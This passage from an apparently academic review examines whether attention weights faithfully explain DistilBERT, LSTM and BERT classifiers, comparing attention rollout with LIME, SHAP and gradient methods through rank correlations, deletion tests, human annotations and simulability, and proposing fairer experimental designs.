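They trained DistilBERT and the LSTM design from the earlier dispute on five datasets, two for sentiment and three for comparing pairs of sentences. Each result is an average over three trained copies of a model, with 500 texts per copy. The five established methods were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares a model's activations with those for a reference input) and two approximations of SHAP. For attention, they used rollout with DistilBERT and the raw weights with the LSTM.

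The measure is Kendall's τ, which compares how two methods order every pair of tokens. A τ of .2 means that the methods agree on 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The attention columns below show the mean of the five comparisons for each dataset.

| Dataset | DistilBERT: rollout and the five methods | DistilBERT: the two SHAP versions | LSTM: attention and the five methods | LSTM: the two SHAP versions |
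|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | .19 | .11 | .22 | .70 |
| SST-2 | .10 | .04 | .13 | .81 |
| MNLI | .22 | .18 | .24 | .40 |
| Quora | .14 | .05 | .05 | .24 |
| SNLI | .17 | .09 | .27 | .22 |

The LSTM results look bad for attention, especially on sentiment. For DistilBERT, however, rollout agrees better with the five methods on all five datasets than two approximations of the same SHAP values agree with each other. Weak correlation between methods therefore isn't enough to show that attention is the faulty explanation of a transformer.

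A strong correlation between two methods doesn't prove that either is good. The highest correlations for DistilBERT, between .39 and .60, are between methods that share part of their calculation, such as integrated gradients and the SHAP version derived from it. Lopardo and colleagues' gradient formula contains the attention weight as a factor, so mean attention and gradients are likely to agree somewhat in their model even if both are misleading.

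Kendall's τ also gives most of its weight to unimportant words. Suppose two methods put the same two words at the top of a 20-word sentence, in the same order, and rank the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs of words, the methods agree on the order of the 37 that include a top word, and their agreements and disagreements on the other 153 cancel out on average. The expected τ is 37/190, or about .19, even though the methods agree completely on the words a reader would look at. In one of Neely and colleagues' examples, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but the average τ was .01.

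Neely and colleagues recommend that people check explanations against their own intuition for each application. This is a sensible test of whether users will accept an explanation, but it checks whether a method agrees with a person rather than with other methods, and neither shows what the model used to make its prediction.

### Weaknesses of the three criteria

Deletion tests measure the model's own behaviour, but the result depends on what replaces the deleted input. In Lopardo and colleagues' formula for LIME, a word scores zero if the placeholder that replaces it receives as much attention and has the same class effect, even if the word contributed most of the prediction.

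The wafer experiment by Jia and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. The first two columns compare setting the highest-scoring pixels to zero with blurring them. The last two use photographs of manufactured products on which people had outlined the defects. All figures come from one training run per model. Lower deletion scores are better. Overlap is the area shared by the explanation and the outlined defect, divided by their combined area.

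| Model and explanation | Wafers, pixels set to zero | Wafers, pixels blurred | Products, deletion | Products, overlap with defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | .221 | .693 | .770 | .244 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | .440 | .700 | .509 | .102 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | .486 | .559 | .413 | .133 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | .544 | .681 | .671 | .141 |

Rollout falls from first place to third when pixels are blurred instead of set to zero. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring leaves part of a small defect visible, which penalises an explanation that marks only a few precise spots. Setting pixels to zero removes the defect completely. Zero is the background value in these images, so it is a more natural replacement here than in a photograph.

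Text has the same problem, because a researcher can delete a word, replace it with a mask token or block attention to it, and each method gives the model a different unusual input. Comprehensiveness scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model and dataset.

In the product photographs, faithfulness and plausibility conflict. Rollout overlaps most with the outlined defects but does worst in the deletion test. The data don't show whether the model relied on something other than the visible defect or the deletion test gave a misleading result.

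Human annotations are also limited when importance is a matter of degree. Neely and colleagues point out that if two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, annotators have no clear way to decide which is more important. A method that scores one much higher than the other could be right about the model and still match the annotations poorly, or be wrong about the model and match them well.

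Simulability depends on who reads the explanation and in what form. In SMaT, the student is trained to match a complete distribution for every training text, so it can learn from the difference between scores of .021 and .019, which a person looking at a coloured text can't do. In the earlier trial with crowdworkers, attention did no better than random words, which gives some reason to think that an explanation that helps the student may not help a person.

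Hong and Roth found that the form of an explanation had a large effect even when the reader was a language model. Adding the most important tokens to the most important sentence reduced the average gain in correct predictions from 13.8 to 8.6 percentage points, although the explanation contained more information. When another language model rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent sentence, the gain was only 1.7 to 2.4 points. Because wording changes the results this much, the test can't measure only the quality of the underlying scores.

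### Testing methods on their own training targets

Each of the three methods that learn from attention is trained on a different one of these criteria, and its main tests use that same criterion.

| Method | Training target | Main tests | Wider evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaT | A student's agreement with the teacher | A student's agreement with the teacher | Agreement with human marks |
| AT2 | Changes in the output when parts of the input are masked | Random deletions and the top-5 drop | Finding relevant passages |
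| ExpNet | Words marked as important | Words marked as important | The same measure on tasks not used in training |

Testing on new texts prevents a method from succeeding by memorising its training examples, but it doesn't show that the criterion measures what a user wants to know. The test also favours the trained method over rules such as the all-layer mean, which were not tuned to it.

Suppose a classifier labels "Dreadful film, 2/10" as negative mainly because of the rating, while annotators mark only "dreadful". A method trained on deletions should rank "2/10" first and do well in a deletion test, while one trained on marked words should rank "dreadful" first and match the annotators. Each would do badly on the other's test, and comparing their published scores would not reveal this. A student might learn from either ranking, since both tokens predict the label.

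A better experiment would compare the fixed rules, the methods that correct attention with values or gradients, and the learned methods on the same model and texts, and report all three criteria for each. To separate the effect of the training target from that of the method's design, researchers could train the same weighted sum of heads three times, once each on deletions, a student's performance and human marks, and test each version on all three criteria.

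If the coefficients trained on deletions also helped students and matched human marks nearly as well as coefficients trained for those purposes, the three criteria would probably reflect a common kind of importance. If each set did well only on its own criterion, no single set of head coefficients would be best, and users would have to choose a purpose first.

Such an experiment would need to report results for misclassified texts separately and train new students with fixed explanations, which SMaT's tests did not do. The deletion tests should also use at least two replacements for the deleted words. A simple word list trained on the same targets would show whether attention adds anything. If always highlighting "dreadful" and "superb" works equally well, the method has learned which words usually matter in film reviews rather than how the model processed a particular review.

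### Attention as a cheap predictor of influence

Eggen and colleagues' 2025 experiments come closer to a fair comparison because they apply many rules to the same BERT models, but they test only faithfulness. One of the rules is proportional to the mean of the [CLS] row across all layers. The figures below are comprehensiveness scores, based on how much the predicted class's probability falls after masking the top-ranked 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens.

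| Explanation | SST-2 (sentiment) | IMDB (sentiment) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .070 | .039 | .020 |
| All-layer mean, [CLS] row | .134 | .133 | .087 |
| Attention between pairs of words, all layers | .098 | .106 | .051 |
| Attention × positive gradient, [CLS] row | .227 | .236 | .144 |
| SHAP | .219 | .178 | .163 |

The all-layer mean closes 43 to 68 per cent of the gap between random scores and SHAP. It does better than attention between pairs of words on all three datasets, which supports reading the [CLS] row when the classifier uses [CLS].

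SHAP's scores may understate its quality. Eggen and colleagues ranked tokens by absolute value, so a word that counts strongly against the prediction could be among the first masked. Masking it would raise the prediction's probability and lower the comprehensiveness score. The gradient method avoids this problem because it keeps only positive effects, which may explain some of its lead on IMDB.

A second test kept only the top 20 per cent of tokens, masked the rest and compared the model's new labels with its original ones. On AG News, the F1 score was .897 with the all-layer mean, .936 with SHAP and .746 with random tokens. On SST-2, the scores were .735, .873 and .630. Attention was nearly as good as SHAP at finding enough words to identify a news topic, but clearly worse for sentiment. This may be because any of several words can identify a topic, while the sentiment of a short sentence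 can depend on one.

Eggen and colleagues argue that tests based on the output may miss what attention shows about how information moves between tokens. That is a reason to keep studying attention patterns, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which words changed a label, since that is a question about the output.

The strongest case for combined attention is that it can be useful without being an explanation in its own right. Serrano and Smith's "noisy" predictor is still useful if it takes little compute and users can measure its errors. The all-layer mean needs only the forward pass that produces the prediction, while the masking method in Jia and colleagues' experiments needed 4,000 passes per image. Training the head coefficients on deletions, as VSTREAM does, reduces the errors and adds almost no compute to each later explanation.

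Combined attention scores are useful for choosing which tokens to test. Removing every token of a 500-token text one at a time takes 500 forward passes after the original prediction. Testing only the 20 per cent with the highest scores takes 100. The final explanation then consists of the measured effects of removing those tokens, including their signs, rather than the attention scores.

This can miss a word that matters but receives little attention, as "not" does in the last layer of the running example. It also has the problems of deletion, including the need to choose a replacement and the failure to detect words that matter only in combination. A user can estimate the first risk by removing each token in turn from a small sample of texts and counting how often the most influential one falls outside the shortlist.
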